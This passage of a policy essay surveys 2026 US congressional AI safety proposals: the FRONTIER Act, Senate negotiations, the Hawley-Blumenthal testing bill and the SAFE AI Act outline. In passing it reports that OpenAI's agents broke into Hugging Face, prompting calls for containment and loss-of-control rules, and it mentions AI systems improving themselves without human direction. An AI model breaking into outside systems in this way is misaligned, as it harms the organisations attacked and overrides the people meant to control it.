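*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that the revision dropped all of the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report a dangerous model to the new under secretary, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

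In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language to the bill on containing AI systems. He also wanted the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The bill already requires developers to report a loss of control. That requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it applies only after control has been lost.

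The House did not act before the election. Saxena wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before a six-week recess and warned against smothering innovation. Trump was more dismissive, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

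### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill in September. Thune, the majority leader, decides which bills reach the floor. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar, of Minnesota, led for the Democrats. They published no text, so their terms are known mainly from a Reuters report, which Stan summarizes, based on Senate aides and others close to the talks.

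The bill would have overridden state AI laws, as the White House wanted. But it would also have placed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The White House had asked for neither measure, and its warning about "open-ended liability" seems to rule out the duty of care.

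The duty of care might have been narrower than its name suggests. Developers would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophes, so the duty would not have helped someone who lost savings to an AI-written scam. Congress could also have left enforcement to the government, so that victims could not have sued under the duty.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts. The main alternative in the House bills is private auditors. Government testers would be more independent, but CAISI would need far more staff, and private auditors might expand faster.

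Cruz had already canceled a committee meeting on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety. By September 29, the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that without agreement between the parties, any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the period between the election and the start of the new Congress.

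The talks show how far the leading Senate Republicans had moved since 2025, when Cruz wanted to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal safety rules. In 2026, he was discussing a federal power to stop an AI company from releasing its product.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them for federal testing before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the tests would include attempts to find a model's weaknesses, and that outside organizations could also evaluate the model.

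The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, and a company that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill partly fits the framework's preference for existing agencies with relevant expertise, since the department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. But the White House wanted agencies to "support development and deployment", not to control developers' access to their customers.

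Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department could even consider nationalization in the plan as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed this.

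In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", which contradicts the framework's reliance on industry-led standards. The bill also does not preempt state laws, so companies would get nothing in return for the testing.

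### The proposals of November 19

After the election, the House proposals became more favorable to the states. On November 19, Trahan proposed a revision that would let states keep stronger laws. In June she had proposed overriding all state laws aimed at AI development, and in July she had narrowed that to laws on three subjects.

On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their models. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The three were still asking experts for advice on the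 text.

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". California, for example, could keep the extra audit standards it adopted in 2026, while developers in states with no frontier law would have to meet the federal minimum. Maloy's support shows that this approach can appeal to Republicans who want to protect their own states' laws. She said it "leaves room for Utah", where the White House had helped kill a state transparency bill earlier in the year.

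A federal floor would give AI companies much less than they wanted, because they would have new federal duties and might still face different rules in California and New York. They might accept a floor if states stopped at the federal standard, but they would have no guarantee that states would do so.

| Proposal | Preemption | New federal office | Developer duties | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
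| The framework | Broad, with carve-outs | None | Almost none for frontier models | States may not penalize developers for others' misuse |
| Blackburn's draft | Frontier risks and digital replicas | Testing program in the Energy Department | Safety reporting and a duty of care | More lawsuits against developers |
| Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | None; CAISI gets a legal basis | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Fines up to $1 million a day; ordinary lawsuits continue |
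| FRONTIER Act, July | Three areas of frontier safety | Under Secretary for AI Security | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Fines up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Senate talks | Yes; extent not published | Undecided | Design against catastrophes | Duty of care |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | None | Testing program in the Energy Department | Testing before release | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
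| SAFE AI Act outline | None for stronger state laws | Not yet settled | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Civil penalties |

### The lame-duck session

Any bill that had not passed by the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027 would expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. That left the FRONTIER Act a month to get a committee vote, pass both chambers and receive Trump's signature. The SAFE AI Act was still only an outline.

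The annual defense bill was the most likely way to pass an AI measure quickly, because lawmakers can attach unrelated provisions to it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, senators were still trying to add child-safety measures to the bill.

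A narrow provision would have a better chance in the defense bill than broad preemption, which Republican leaders failed to add in 2025. The bill's supporters need votes from both parties and have a reason to drop anything that might delay it. But a few provisions on AI would fall far short of the national standard that Michael Kratsios wanted by the end of the year.

### The next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told colleagues that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Even with 56, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, so the filibuster will give Republicans the influence it gave Democrats in 2026.

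Hickenlooper addressed the letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, rivals for majority leader, and asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. He wanted outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also asked the Senate to consider setting up a select committee on AI and banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

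Van Hollen, of Maryland, replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His position on liability is almost the opposite of the White House's. He also proposed a joint House and Senate committee and wanted to start with bills that already had bipartisan support.

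Control of the committees will matter as much as the leadership race. *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again. As chair, she would decide which AI bills the committee considers, a power Cruz had in 2026.

Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every senator voted, even 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. Democrats can block the broad preemption the White House requested, but to enact their own safety rules they will probably need Trump's agreement or many Republican votes to override him. Trump would have little reason to sign federal minimum standards that left the state laws in place, unless the public demanded them or Democrats offered him something else.
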